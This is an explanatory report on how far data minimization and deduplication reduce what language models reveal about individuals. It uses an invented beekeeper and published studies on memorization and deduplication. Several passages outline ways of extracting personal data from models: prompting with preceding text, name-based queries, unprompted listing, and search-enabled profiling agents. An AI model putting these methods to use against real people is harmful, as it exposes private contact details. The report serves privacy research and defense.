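# How much training-data minimization reduces what language models reveal about individuals

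## What can a model reveal about a person, and what does data minimization change?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, much of it from the web. That text contains personal details, meaning any information about an identifiable person, such as names on staff pages, addresses in public records, and illnesses in forum posts. Some of these details can appear in a model's output. One response is data minimization, which limits the personal details in the training text to those needed for its purpose, by leaving out records or removing information within them.

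Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the whole corpus through the model and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make each next token more probable given the ones before it. Pretraining treats a phone number like any other sequence of tokens. In post-training, the developer turns the model into a usable assistant by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and using reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as requests for private information about people. OpenAI, for instance, fine-tunes its models to reject such requests even when the information is already online.

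OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of training text: the public internet, partner companies, and material that users, trainers and researchers supply. *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (King and Saade, 2026) points out that personal data inevitably gets into datasets this large unless developers work to keep it out, but that its presence does not guarantee that a model will ever output it.

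### Four routes to one phone number

Hanne Dekker, an invented person, looks after new members for a small beekeeping club. The club's web page includes the line "To join, ring Hanne Dekker on 555 0142", and the page is in a training corpus.

In verbatim repetition, the prompt recreates the text that surrounded a piece of information on the original page, and the model continues it. For example, someone types "To join, ring Hanne Dekker on" and the model adds her phone number. In association recall, someone asks for Hanne Dekker's phone number and gives only her name, so a correct answer depends on a link between name and number that holds outside the original sentence. The person asking needs to know much less in this case, and may never have come across the club's page.

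Attribute inference does not require the page. Suppose Hanne also posts on a gardening forum under a pseudonym and mentions a tram line, a late frost and a school closure. If a user pastes the posts into a chatbot and asks where the author lives, the model may well name the right town from what it encodes about trams and weather. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) treats the split between memorization and inference as fundamental. The split also complicates the evidence, because a model that outputs a true fact about someone may have derived it from demographics or from data about other people, as King and Saade note. Home towns and political views are much easier to infer this way than phone numbers, whose last digits can't be derived from other facts.

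The remaining route is lookup, in which a chatbot with a search tool can fetch the club's page when asked and copy the number from it. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe a case in which ChatGPT's deep research feature, which browses many pages to answer one question, found the name of a person's cat in a comment embedded in an HTML tag. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions, so the name was more sensitive than it might seem.

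If the developer deletes the club's page from the training corpus, the model loses its source for verbatim repetition and, unless another page pairs the name with the number, for association recall. The deletion does not affect the forum posts or the live web page. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the same general point about retrieval, that a defence against memorization does not stop a system from fetching documents its user should not have.

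Mireshghallah and Li think researchers have focused on the wrong routes. They classified 1,322 AI privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 48.4% concerned training-data leakage, 5.8% attribute inference and 0.2% (about three papers) gathering facts through search. A language model sorted the papers and only 50 were checked, so the smallest share is rough. They also argue that verbatim repetition of pretraining text is an overrated threat and that fine-tuning carries more risk because it uses small datasets and repeated passes. Their argument is about research priorities and doesn't settle how well minimization works on the two routes it does affect.

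### What counts as memorized

Memorization is a model's retention of specific training content, shown when the model can reproduce it. Extraction is getting that content out of the model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) sets out the two standard tests. Gen(*p*) denotes the model's output on a prompt *p*.

- A passage *x* is *discoverably* memorized if the training set contains *p* followed by *x*, and Gen(*p*) = *x*. The tester supplies the true preceding text and checks whether the model completes it word for word.
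- A passage *x* from the training set is *extractably* memorized if someone without access to that set can construct any prompt *p* for which Gen(*p*) = *x*.

For Hanne, the first test prompts the model with the club page up to the word "on", while the second allows any prompt, including her name alone. Only people who hold the training data can run the first test, and Nasr and colleagues treat its result as an upper bound on what an outsider could recover. Terms vary between papers. If a model can complete a passage from its first *k* tokens, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the passage "*k*-discoverable", while *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) calls it "*k*-extractable". Readers comparing rates therefore have to check which prompts the testers used.

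Exact matching also doesn't count an output of "5550142" without the space, even though it reveals the number. Some researchers therefore count approximate memorization, where the edit distance between the output and the original (roughly, the number of small changes needed to turn one into the other) is below a chosen threshold.

Tests that count only long matches can also miss short personal details. In their own measurements, Nasr and colleagues counted a success only when at least 50 tokens in a row matched the training data. They chose 50 because news articles written after the training sets shared no run longer than 25 tokens with them, apart from direct quotations, and they doubled that figure for safety. A phone number is only a few tokens long, so this kind of test would detect Hanne's only if the model reproduced a long stretch of the page along with it.

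Looser tests for memorization produce more false positives. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, by giving it the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had trained on and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. The model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The later passages, which it could not have memorized, implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was text the model could predict without having memorized it. With 50-token continuations, the figures fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. Cooper and colleagues conclude that a claim of memorization requires showing that the model gives the training text a higher probability than it gives to similar text from outside the training set.

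A fair test would compare Hanne's number with phone numbers on similar club pages posted after the training cutoff. The false-alarm rate should be lower for phone numbers than for encyclopedia sentences, because arbitrary digits are harder to guess than the end of a sentence, though an area code is easy to guess from a town. A prompt that already contains the number can't show that the model memorized it, because a capable model will repeat any text a user tells it to.

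In the same work, Cooper and colleagues distinguish memorized content from extractable content. They call content "extractable" only if it passes the matched comparison and a person could also obtain it within a realistic number of queries. If one attempt yields a passage with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts yield it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand queries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Passages of some books passed the matched comparison in Llama 3.1 70B at probabilities that low or lower, so the parameters held information about them that nobody could get out by sampling.

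The test controls false alarms but not misses. If a developer removes some copies of the club's page and then fails to extract the number, the developer has learned only that the prompts tried didn't work. Others may still be able to recover the number.

### What minimization requires, and what it removes

The legal principle of data minimization comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary in relation to the purposes" of the processing. A hospital predicting one disease can ask which patient fields improve the prediction, but "necessary" is harder to define for a general-purpose model. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) observe in *SoK*, a survey of minimization across machine learning, that the wording is simple in concept but hard to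 apply when looser minimization slightly improves accuracy.

The taxonomy classifies minimization by what the developer removes. Horizontal minimization leaves out whole records, so the club's page never enters training. Vertical minimization keeps the record but reduces the information in it by suppressing a detail (omitting a phone number), generalizing it (giving a county instead of a street) or perturbing it (changing a value). Another category covers transformations such as encryption or numerical encodings, which are less relevant to choosing text for a corpus.

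Leaving out records lowers the average risk across a population but does little for the people whose records remain. If a developer has a thousand pages like the club's, each with a different secretary's number, and drops 900 at random, the average exposure across the thousand secretaries falls steeply. But if Hanne's page is among the hundred that remain, it still shows her full number. Her risk can even rise if the developer does the same amount of training on the remaining pages, because each is then used ten times as often, and Staab and colleagues note that this kind of repetition raises the risk of memorization. They also point out a mismatch with the law, since data protection rules concern individuals while attackers' success rates describe populations.

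Removing information from a record only partly protects the people who stay in the corpus. A page with the number removed still gives Hanne's name, her hobby and probably her town. Because such details correlate, Staab and colleagues call it naive to measure privacy by counting fields. The usual selection methods also need the full collection first, so they may protect Hanne from the model's users while the developer keeps a complete copy that could be stolen.

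In practice developers of language models have these levers:

- **Source exclusion:** leave out whole websites or datasets, such as people-search sites.
- **Deduplication:** remove repeated passages, so that training covers Hanne's number once and not on forty copies of the page.
- **Masking:** replace the number with a placeholder and keep the rest of the page.
- **Corpus size:** train on more text, so that the page makes up a smaller share of the whole, an effect known as dilution.
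- **Order:** place sensitive text earlier in training, since models are more likely to memorize what comes late, as King and Saade report.

Deduplication fits the taxonomy awkwardly. Staab and colleagues class it as data selection, which makes it horizontal, but removing thirty-nine of forty copies leaves Hanne in the corpus and changes only how often her number appears. Corpus size and order fit even less well, because they can change what a model memorizes without removing any personal details.

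### When is a model anonymous?

Under European law, a model is anonymous if none of Hanne's details can come out of it. The GDPR doesn't protect anonymous information, so developers have good reason to claim that their models are anonymous. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, set a test for such claims in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. For any person in the training data, the likelihood that someone extracts their personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators decide case by case and must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to obtain the data. A model open to the public may have to withstand more of these means than a model that only employees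 can use.

Because the test covers "any person", dropping 900 of the thousand pages does not meet it while Hanne's number remains easy to obtain. The EDPB lists source selection, minimization and filtering before training, and privacy-preserving training methods among the things regulators should examine, but none of them is decisive alone. It treats measures that act on a model's outputs separately. These can make a query less likely to bring out personal data, but they may do nothing against a person with direct access to the model. The same limit applies to refusal training.

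The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a policy group, argues in *LLMs Are Not Databases* that a model keeps no retrievable records, although such rules often assume it does. According to ICLE, a model's parameters encode probabilities over sequences of tokens, and most statements it produces about people are reconstructions or inventions. ICLE argues that privacy risk arises when an output discloses something, and that regulating the parameters as if they were a table of entries would burden useful technology for little gain in privacy.

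The EDPB and ICLE disagree less about how models store personal data than the title of ICLE's brief suggests. The EDPB accepts that models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate, but it holds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters and that information can relate to a person however a machine encodes it. The findings of Cooper and colleagues support the EDPB on this point, since a model cannot give a training passage a far higher probability than comparable text unless its parameters retain some information about that passage. The findings also partly support ICLE, because much of what a model retains may be impossible to extract in practice. The brief's legal analysis applies less well to the GDPR because it surveys American statutes, under which liability mostly follows disclosure or misuse, while the GDPR also regulates the processing itself.

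ICLE maintains in its brief that models seldom reproduce one-off details about private people unless those details have been widely copied on the web. That would reassure Hanne if her club has only one page and nobody has copied it. But ICLE also lists phone numbers and stock contact lines among the strings that models reproduce most easily.

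## How much personal detail do models actually reproduce?

Phone numbers are among the hardest strings to reproduce for the open research models that outsiders can test, although ICLE's list puts them among the easiest. The training text of these models is public, so researchers can pick a detail from it and check whether the model can complete it. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran this check on Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same corpus, the Pile. They estimate that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses (which identify devices on a network) and 300,000 North American phone numbers.

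### What Pythia completed

Subramani and colleagues searched the Pile with pattern-matching software, checked a sample of the matches by hand, and kept 483 genuine email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers. They prompted each model with up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded each item in its original document. The model continued the text by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and succeeded if it reproduced the whole item exactly.

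The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, completed 13.6% of the details, and the smallest, with 160 million, completed 2.7%. The table breaks these rates down by type. The item counts are derived from the published percentages.

| Type of detail | Items | 160M model | 6.9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 214 | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 127 | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| Phone numbers | 61 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
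| Phone numbers with +1 country code | 81 | 1.2% | 4.9% |

Email and IP addresses account for nearly all of the growth with model size, though the 2.8-billion-parameter model did as well on them as the 6.9-billion one. The rates for phone numbers show no clear trend, but they are based on small counts. The largest model completed two numbers out of 61 and four out of 81. The 13.6% rate comes from a sample that Subramani and colleagues spread evenly across types of detail and genres of text, so it doesn't represent the Pile as a whole, where email addresses outnumber phone numbers by about forty to one.

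To study how training length and prompt length affect memorization, they used a score that gives partial credit: one minus the edit distance between the output and the true detail as a fraction of the detail's length. Their abstract links more pretraining to more memorization, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model's average score barely changed between 70,000 training steps and the full 143,000. They tested no earlier checkpoints, so most of the memorization may have happened in the first half of training.

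Shorter prompts lowered the score, but it still averaged 0.34 with only 10 tokens of context. This average makes the leakage look worse than it is, because a wrong address can still earn partial credit. If the true address is hanne.dekker@gmail.com and the model writes another person's Gmail address, the shared ending alone earns about 0.45.

Partial matches raise a similar doubt. Of the 61 phone numbers without a country code, the 6.9-billion-parameter model got the area code right for 12 and the whole number right for two. It could have inferred an area code from a town mentioned in the prompt. Subramani and colleagues did not repeat the test on details absent from Pythia's training data, the control Cooper and colleagues used, so their figures mix memorization with good guesses.

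### Guessing an address from a name

Suppose Hanne Dekker's employer gives all staff email addresses in the form first.last@company.com. A model that has seen many such addresses can complete hers from her name and the company's, whether or not hers was in the training text. It can't work out her phone number, 555 0142, in the same way, and a random seven-digit guess is right about once in ten million tries. But if the prompt includes the club's fax number, 555 0143, the model only has to guess the last digit.

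Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measure how much of a personal detail the prompt already contains. Their "cue" score is the length of the longest run of characters that the prompt and the detail share, divided by the length of the detail, ignoring case and punctuation. For an email address, they score the part before the @ sign and the domain (without its ending) separately, then average the two scores, weighted by length.

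The prompt "name: Hanne Dekker, email:" contains all eleven letters of "hannedekker" in order, but the longest piece of "company" it contains is "an", so the cue is (11 + 2) / 18, or 0.72. For a Gmail address it would be 15/16, or 0.94, because "email" contains four of the five letters of "gmail". The fax number gives a cue of 6/7 for the phone number, and Hanne's name alone gives zero.

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models with 560 million to 13 billion parameters, all trained on the public web corpus mC4. They collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from that corpus, keeping only cases where they could tie one name to the contact details. They then tried several ways of getting the models to reproduce those details.

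Given the 100 tokens that preceded each detail, the 13-billion-parameter model completed 1.08% of the email addresses (527) and 0.23% of the phone numbers (118). The email addresses it completed had an average cue score of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for those it missed. The gap was wider for phone numbers, at 0.85 compared with 0.18. In every language, the model completed almost none of the details with a cue score below 0.5. Many of the completed phone numbers followed a fax number or a neighbouring extension that differed by a digit or two, and half of them were French.

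Prompts built around the person's name, which test association recall, succeeded much less often. With the 13-billion-parameter model, about 0.06% of these prompts for an email address succeeded, and 143 of the 172 successes were Gmail addresses, mostly in obvious formats. The model produced a correct phone number 12 times. All 12 numbers were Russian, and each time the prompt also included an email address that contained the number's digits.

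A high cue does not prove that the model guessed the address, because it may have memorized one that is also easy to guess. Stronger evidence comes from 16,826 cases whose email addresses never appeared in the training data. At each level of cue, the models completed these addresses about as often as the addresses in the sample that they had trained on.

At least three of the 645 completions look like real memorization, because they are hard to explain as guesses. The tables for the 13-billion-parameter model include a Belarusian email address with a cue of zero, an English phone number with a cue of 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33. There could be a few more in languages with several successes, for which only averages are available.

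Luo and colleagues also asked for personal details without naming anyone, using prompts such as "Please list some phone numbers". The 13-billion-parameter model's answers included 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, about 0.3% of the candidates of each type. Luo and colleagues consider this negligible, partly because many outputs were generic, such as addresses that begin with "info@". Some of the phone numbers may match real ones by chance, because the model produced hundreds of thousands of plausible numbers. The paper doesn't estimate how many chance matches to expect, so the result is hard to interpret.

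### Why the two studies differ so much

The largest Pythia model tested completed 19.6% of email addresses, while the largest multilingual model completed about 1%. Guessing cannot explain this gap, because Luo and colleagues' 1% still includes guesses. One possible reason is that they let the model write only 15 tokens, which may cut off long addresses. The difference in training corpora seems to matter less. Luo and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-J-6B, which was trained on the Pile, as Pythia was, using the energy company Enron's emails from that corpus. The model completed 0.95% of the addresses, again mostly where the prompt gave strong cues.

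The choice of addresses probably matters most. A software project's support address may appear at the bottom of thousands of pages, which gives a model many chances to learn it. Luo and colleagues kept only contact details they could tie to one named person, which excludes many addresses of this kind. Subramani and colleagues sampled whatever genuine addresses their software found, and they do not report separate rates for private people and organizations. The lower figure is probably the better guide for someone like Hanne, with one page on a small club's site.

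Data minimization can reduce only the personal details that a model has memorized. Deleting Hanne's page cannot stop a model from guessing her work address, because the model learned the pattern from everyone else's. An experiment that counts such guesses as leaks will therefore make minimization look less effective than it is.

### Why tests also miss things

The count that remains after excluding guesses is a lower bound on what a model has memorized, partly because greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token. If a model would give Hanne's number in one answer out of ten, greedy decoding may never produce it, while ten random samples would include it at least once about 65% of the time.

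Measurements that count only exact matches miss some memorization. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* describes work by Ippolito and colleagues in which including close matches doubled the measured amount. Slow checking can also limit how much memorization researchers confirm. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and checked each match by hand with web searches. The matches they confirmed made up only about 0.00001% of the training data, mostly because this was slow.

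Pattern-matching software also misses personal details that have no fixed format. It can find an email address, but not a sentence about somebody's divorce or illness. Neither Subramani and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues measured how often models reproduce such facts, which can do more harm than a phone number.

Models reproduce some types of detail more often than others, partly because a long string is correct only if every part is. A model with a 90% chance of getting each of ten digits right would get the whole number right only 35% of the time. Similarly, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model got the first of an IP address's four numbers right in 32% of cases, the last in 20%, and the full address in 14%. Email addresses are easier because much of the string is a name, a common word or a familiar domain. Street addresses may be harder still. The same survey describes tests on Meta's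 OPT models in which Kim and colleagues extracted street addresses less often than email addresses or phone numbers.

### What developers report about released models

The training text of most commercial models is secret, so outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models that anyone can download, describes taking passages from across the training data, giving the model 50 tokens and comparing the next 50 it produces with the original. Google counts a passage as exactly memorized if all 50 match, and as approximately memorized if the output is within an edit distance of 10%.

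By this measure, memorization has fallen steeply. Google shows the rates only on a chart, but *Masking Private Data in Training Sets*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives figures. The first Gemma model with 2 billion parameters reproduced about 1% of the passages, its Gemma 2 successor 0.04%, and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model 0.0005%. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues (2025) ran the test on about a million passages, so these rates correspond to roughly 10,000, 400 and 5 passages. They trained their own model with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the result, and it reproduced none of the passages.

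Sinha and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in the models' architecture and training recipe. Google also filters certain personal information out of its training data, but it has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the filters, so the decline can't be credited to data minimization.

For the Gemma 3 models, Google also ran the memorized outputs through its commercial software for detecting sensitive data and found no personal information. The software tends to flag too much, which makes the result more convincing, but there was little text to search. If a third of all memorized passages contained personal details, there would still be about a 13% chance that five passages picked at random contained none. The larger Gemma 3 models memorized somewhat more than the smallest, so the software had more of their text to search. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same result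 for Google's commercial models.

This test requires long matches, so it can miss short details such as phone numbers, which Google's software would then never examine. A rate for phone numbers alone, like the one for Pythia, would include them.

The newest report in the series, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), says that Google filtered the training data to remove "certain personal information" and to reduce the risk of recitation. It gives no memorization rate, so readers cannot tell whether the rate kept falling.

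### Asking about people by name

Another approach is to ask a model about real people and check the answers. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) describes a test in which a model rates the probability of a true fact about a named person and of 100 false alternatives of the same kind. The statements are worded in several ways, and the score is the share of wordings for which the model rates the true fact most probable. Random guessing would score about 1%.

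Smaller models rarely picked out the true fact. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised scores for every kind of fact except sex or gender. Pythia and the multilingual models had no such training, which matters when comparing them with deployed chatbots. But names can be cues here too, since a Dutch-sounding name makes a Dutch birthplace a good guess.

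*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) came closer to what a curious stranger would do by giving AI systems the full names and main affiliations of academics and checking the claims they returned. Without web search, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, refused 10% of the requests and made an average of 3.7 claims per person, none of them correct. With search, 71% of its claims were correct. An agent built for the audit, also running on GPT-4o, returned about 70 claims per person, 92% of them correct.

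GPT-4o's failure without search is consistent with the low rates that Luo and colleagues found for name-based prompts, though other prompts might have worked. The figures with search reflect information on the live web, which training-data minimization does not affect.

The evidence on deployed systems thus doesn't show how often a current chatbot, without search, gives a private person's real contact details because it memorized them, which is what minimization is supposed to reduce. Google's tests cover long passages, and auditors who query models by name can't separate memorized facts from good guesses unless they know what was in the training data. Researchers can tell the two apart in open models, but the ones in these tests are small and old by current standards. Newer open models don't fully solve the problem. Subramani and colleagues considered OLMo, whose training data is also public,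 but its developers had already filtered and masked personal details in the corpus, so it can't be used to show what a model would reproduce without those steps. Researchers can get around this by planting known biographies in a corpus before training, as the Hubble developers did.

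## How much does removing duplicates help?

Developers adopted deduplication, the removal of repeated text, largely because it makes training cheaper without making models worse, but it also turned out to help privacy. Nobody has to judge which text is personal, because the software only detects repetition.

### How the software finds repeats

Comparing every passage in a web-sized corpus with every other passage would take far too long. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) described two faster methods, and many developers have since used one or both.

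Exact substring matching finds runs of at least 50 tokens that occur word for word in more than one place. The software joins all the documents into one long sequence and alphabetically sorts its suffixes, where a suffix is the text from some starting point to the end. In the sequence "ring Hanne today or email Hanne tomorrow", sorting puts "Hanne today or email Hanne tomorrow" next to "Hanne tomorrow" because both begin with "Hanne". Repeated passages always end up together, so the software can find them by comparing each entry with the next. The sorted list, called a suffix array, stores only starting positions, which keeps it manageable for a large corpus. When two documents share a long enough run, the software cuts the run from one of them and keeps the rest of both.

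The other method, MinHash, looks for whole documents that are nearly the same.

1. The software breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together (the Jaccard index).
2. A hash function turns each run into an arbitrary-looking number, and the software keeps the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals *s*.
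3. The software does this with 9,000 hash functions and splits the results into 450 groups of 20. Two documents become candidates if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *s*²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.
4. The software compares the candidates in full and treats them as duplicates if the edit distance between them is less than 20% of the longer document's length.

Under the formula in step 3, the chance that two documents become candidates rises sharply with their similarity, from less than 2% at a similarity of 0.6 to 99.5% at 0.8.

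Suppose Hanne Dekker's beekeeping club posts a 400-token notice every month and changes one token in forty, such as a date or a room number. No two notices share a run longer than 39 tokens, so exact matching misses them. MinHash catches them about 94% of the time, because their similarity is about 0.78. Suppose instead that a local newspaper and a gardening site publish different 1,000-token articles about bees, and both paste in the same 60-token paragraph about the club. Exact matching finds the paragraph, but MinHash misses it because the articles share only about 3% of their five-token runs. If the articles share only the line "To join, ring Hanne Dekker on 555 0142", both methods miss it.

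Real corpora contain many exact and near duplicates. Lee and colleagues examined C4, a public collection of web pages whose makers had already removed repeated paragraphs. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs still occurred 61,036 times. Exact matching flagged 7.2% of the tokens in C4, and MinHash, which detects near-duplicates, flagged 3.0% of the documents. Many of the near-duplicates were machine-made pages, such as flight adverts that differed only in cities and months.

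### Ten times less copied text

To measure the effect on memorization, Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the original C4, one on a version without near-duplicate documents, and one on a version without exact repeats. They then generated 100,000 passages from each model without a prompt, and counted a token as memorized if it belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in the training data.

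After one pass over the data, 1.93% of the original model's output was memorized by this measure, compared with 0.19% for the model trained without near-duplicates and 0.14% for the model trained without exact repeats. The deduplicated models' rates were ten to fourteen times lower. After a second pass they were only six to nine times lower, mainly because the deduplicated models copied more than before. This is probably because a second pass shows a model every passage again, restoring some of the repetition that deduplication removed.

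Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that a few extra copies of a string in the training data make a model much more likely to reproduce it. They generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each 100-character string from the training data appeared. On average, a string with ten copies appeared about a thousand times as often as a string with one, compared with ten times as often if models copied in proportion to their training data. Strings with a single copy hardly ever appeared. The pattern held for different model sizes, string lengths and ways of sampling the output.

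If ten times as many copies lead to a thousand times as much output, output could be growing with the cube of the number of copies. Under that rule, removing half the copies of Hanne's page would cut the output of its text to an eighth. The real curves may not follow this rule exactly, but they are steep enough that removing some copies helps even when the software misses others.

Kandpal and colleagues also retested two of the models from the 2021 experiment. In a million samples, the model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character passages from its training data, and the model trained without exact repeats produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. This confirms the earlier result with a different count but isn't independent evidence, because the models were the same.

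An attacker who collects such output still has to work out which parts are copied from the training data. Kandpal and colleagues tried three methods of telling copied passages from new ones. Two worked much less well on the deduplicated model. The third, which compares the model's probabilities with those of another language model, ranked a copied passage above a new one 87% of the time, down from 88% before deduplication. Deduplication made leaks much rarer, but an attacker could still recognize many of those that remained.

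The effect on personal details is less clear. Lee and colleagues counted all copied text alike, whether it was a phone number or a stock phrase, and so did Kandpal and colleagues. Lee and colleagues noticed that much of the text they counted was fairly harmless. When copied text falls tenfold, copied phone numbers could fall by more or less than that. Lee and colleagues also warned that deduplication is not enough to protect bank passwords or medical records, which they think developers should keep out of training data.

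### Where the benefit shrinks

In these experiments, the models mostly wrote freely. Prompting a model with the text that preceded a passage in the training data, as in the test for discoverable memorization, is a harder test of deduplication. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran this test on the same 1.5-billion-parameter models in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, grouping passages by how often they appeared in the original C4.

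The model trained on the original data completed 3.6% of passages with fewer than 35 copies, and the model trained without exact repeats completed 1.2%. Deduplication cut memorization of these passages to a third, a smaller improvement than in unprompted text. It helped for passages with up to about 100 copies but made no difference for those with more. Passages with at least 408 copies were the easiest to extract.

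Exact matching should have reduced even these passages to one copy each, but Carlini and colleagues suspect that the software left many slightly different versions behind, since any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text has to use a narrow definition of a duplicate. Some passages may also be predictable enough to complete without memorization. In a related test, GPT-2 correctly completed about 6% of passages from the Pile, a corpus it was not trained on, and most of these were number sequences, common phrases and similar text. Highly repeated text probably contains more such material than ordinary web pages do.

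A later comparison found almost no benefit. Pythia's developers released versions of their models trained on the full Pile and on a deduplicated Pile, and Nasr and colleagues estimated how many distinct 50-token passages an outsider could extract from each. Deduplication lowered the estimate for the 1.4-billion-parameter models by 5%, from 4.37 million to 4.15 million. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models, the estimate was 6.76 million with or without deduplication. Memorized text made up a slightly larger share of the deduplicated models' output, at 0.58% versus 0.45% for the smaller model and 0.60% versus 0.55% for the larger. The estimates are extrapolations and tend to be too low, but a tenfold reduction would probably still have shown up.

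Nasr and colleagues didn't investigate why the benefit was so small. Part of the reason may be that Pythia's developers removed only near-duplicate documents, which leaves repeated paragraphs inside otherwise different pages. That can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues got a tenfold reduction from removing near-duplicate documents alone.

The amount of training may also matter. Lee and colleagues trained each model for about two passes over its own corpus, so the models with smaller corpora trained on less text in total. Pythia's developers kept the total amount of training the same, which meant more passes over the deduplicated corpus. In one model that Kandpal and colleagues studied, doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the output of training text at every level of duplication. A developer who replaces the removed duplicates with more passes over the remaining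 text can therefore lose part of the benefit of deduplication.

### Near-copies also count

Carlini and colleagues' suspicion about leftover versions matters only if a model can learn a passage from copies that differ. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) tested whether models can do this, using 100-token passages that a language model generated for the experiment. They added each passage and several altered copies to a training set, then trained an existing model further on that set. They then measured how well they could tell from the model's probabilities which passages it had seen.

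To compare altered copies with exact ones, they repeated the experiment with exact copies and looked for the number of exact copies that produced the same result. If ten altered copies have the same effect as six exact ones, each altered copy counts as 0.6 of an exact copy. The table gives these values. The two rows on replaced tokens cover four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the other rows cover only GPT-Neo 1.3B.

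| Change made to each copy | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 1 random token inserted between 20-token blocks | 0.83 |
| 10 random tokens inserted between 20-token blocks | 0.70 |
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | 0.53 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Whole passage paraphrased by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

Two copies with a tenth of their tokens changed therefore increase memorization more than one exact copy. Shilov and colleagues call this "mosaic memory" because the model pieces a passage together from overlapping fragments. When they prompted the model, altered copies also raised the risk of approximate reproduction by a similar amount.

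Exact matching easily misses copies with incidental edits. Four evenly spaced changes in a 100-token passage leave no shared run of 50 tokens, so a filter with the usual 50-token threshold keeps both versions. If forty websites carry Hanne's page and each changes a tenth of its words, the model learns about as much as it would from 25 identical pages, assuming the effects add up as they did in the experiments.

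Shilov and colleagues then searched for near-copies in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its makers had already removed near-duplicate documents, which cut the original data by half. The researchers picked 100 passages that each still had about 1,000 exact copies. They searched 5% of the corpus and extrapolated that each passage also had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50 edits. Deleting every exact match of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 near-copies of each passage within 20 edits. Wikipedia articles on French communes are a typical case, since they follow one template and differ mainly in the name and a few facts.

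These counts describe some of the most repeated text in the corpus. A private person's page will rarely have a thousand copies, so although the figures show that filters leave many near-copies behind, they don't show how many concern people like Hanne. The models were also small, and the researchers added the passages after the models' main training.

An earlier paper by the same team, *Mosaic Memory* (2024), found a similar problem in the Pile. Almost 30% of its repeated passages also had at least one near-copy with at most four changed tokens, and a tenth had as many near-copies as exact copies. The older experiments counted only exact copies, so a passage they recorded as having ten copies may have had twenty that the model could learn from. This makes the precise shape of their curves less certain, but not the finding that more repetition leads to more memorization.

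### One person in fifty different documents

A stricter filter could remove many of these near-copies, but it would do little about a person whose details appear in otherwise unrelated documents. Suppose Hanne's name and phone number are on the club's page, in the minutes of a parish meeting, in the programme for a honey show, in an advert for second-hand hives, and in 46 other documents, all with different subjects and wording. The software finds no duplicates, so the training data still contains her name beside her number fifty times.

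Lowering the threshold for exact matching wouldn't solve this. A name and a phone number take up perhaps ten tokens, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also catch many harmless phrases. Shilov and colleagues warn that even a threshold of 20 tokens would probably remove valuable text and could leave gaps in the middle of documents. Filters that compare the meaning of whole documents wouldn't help either, because meeting minutes and an advert for hives differ in meaning.

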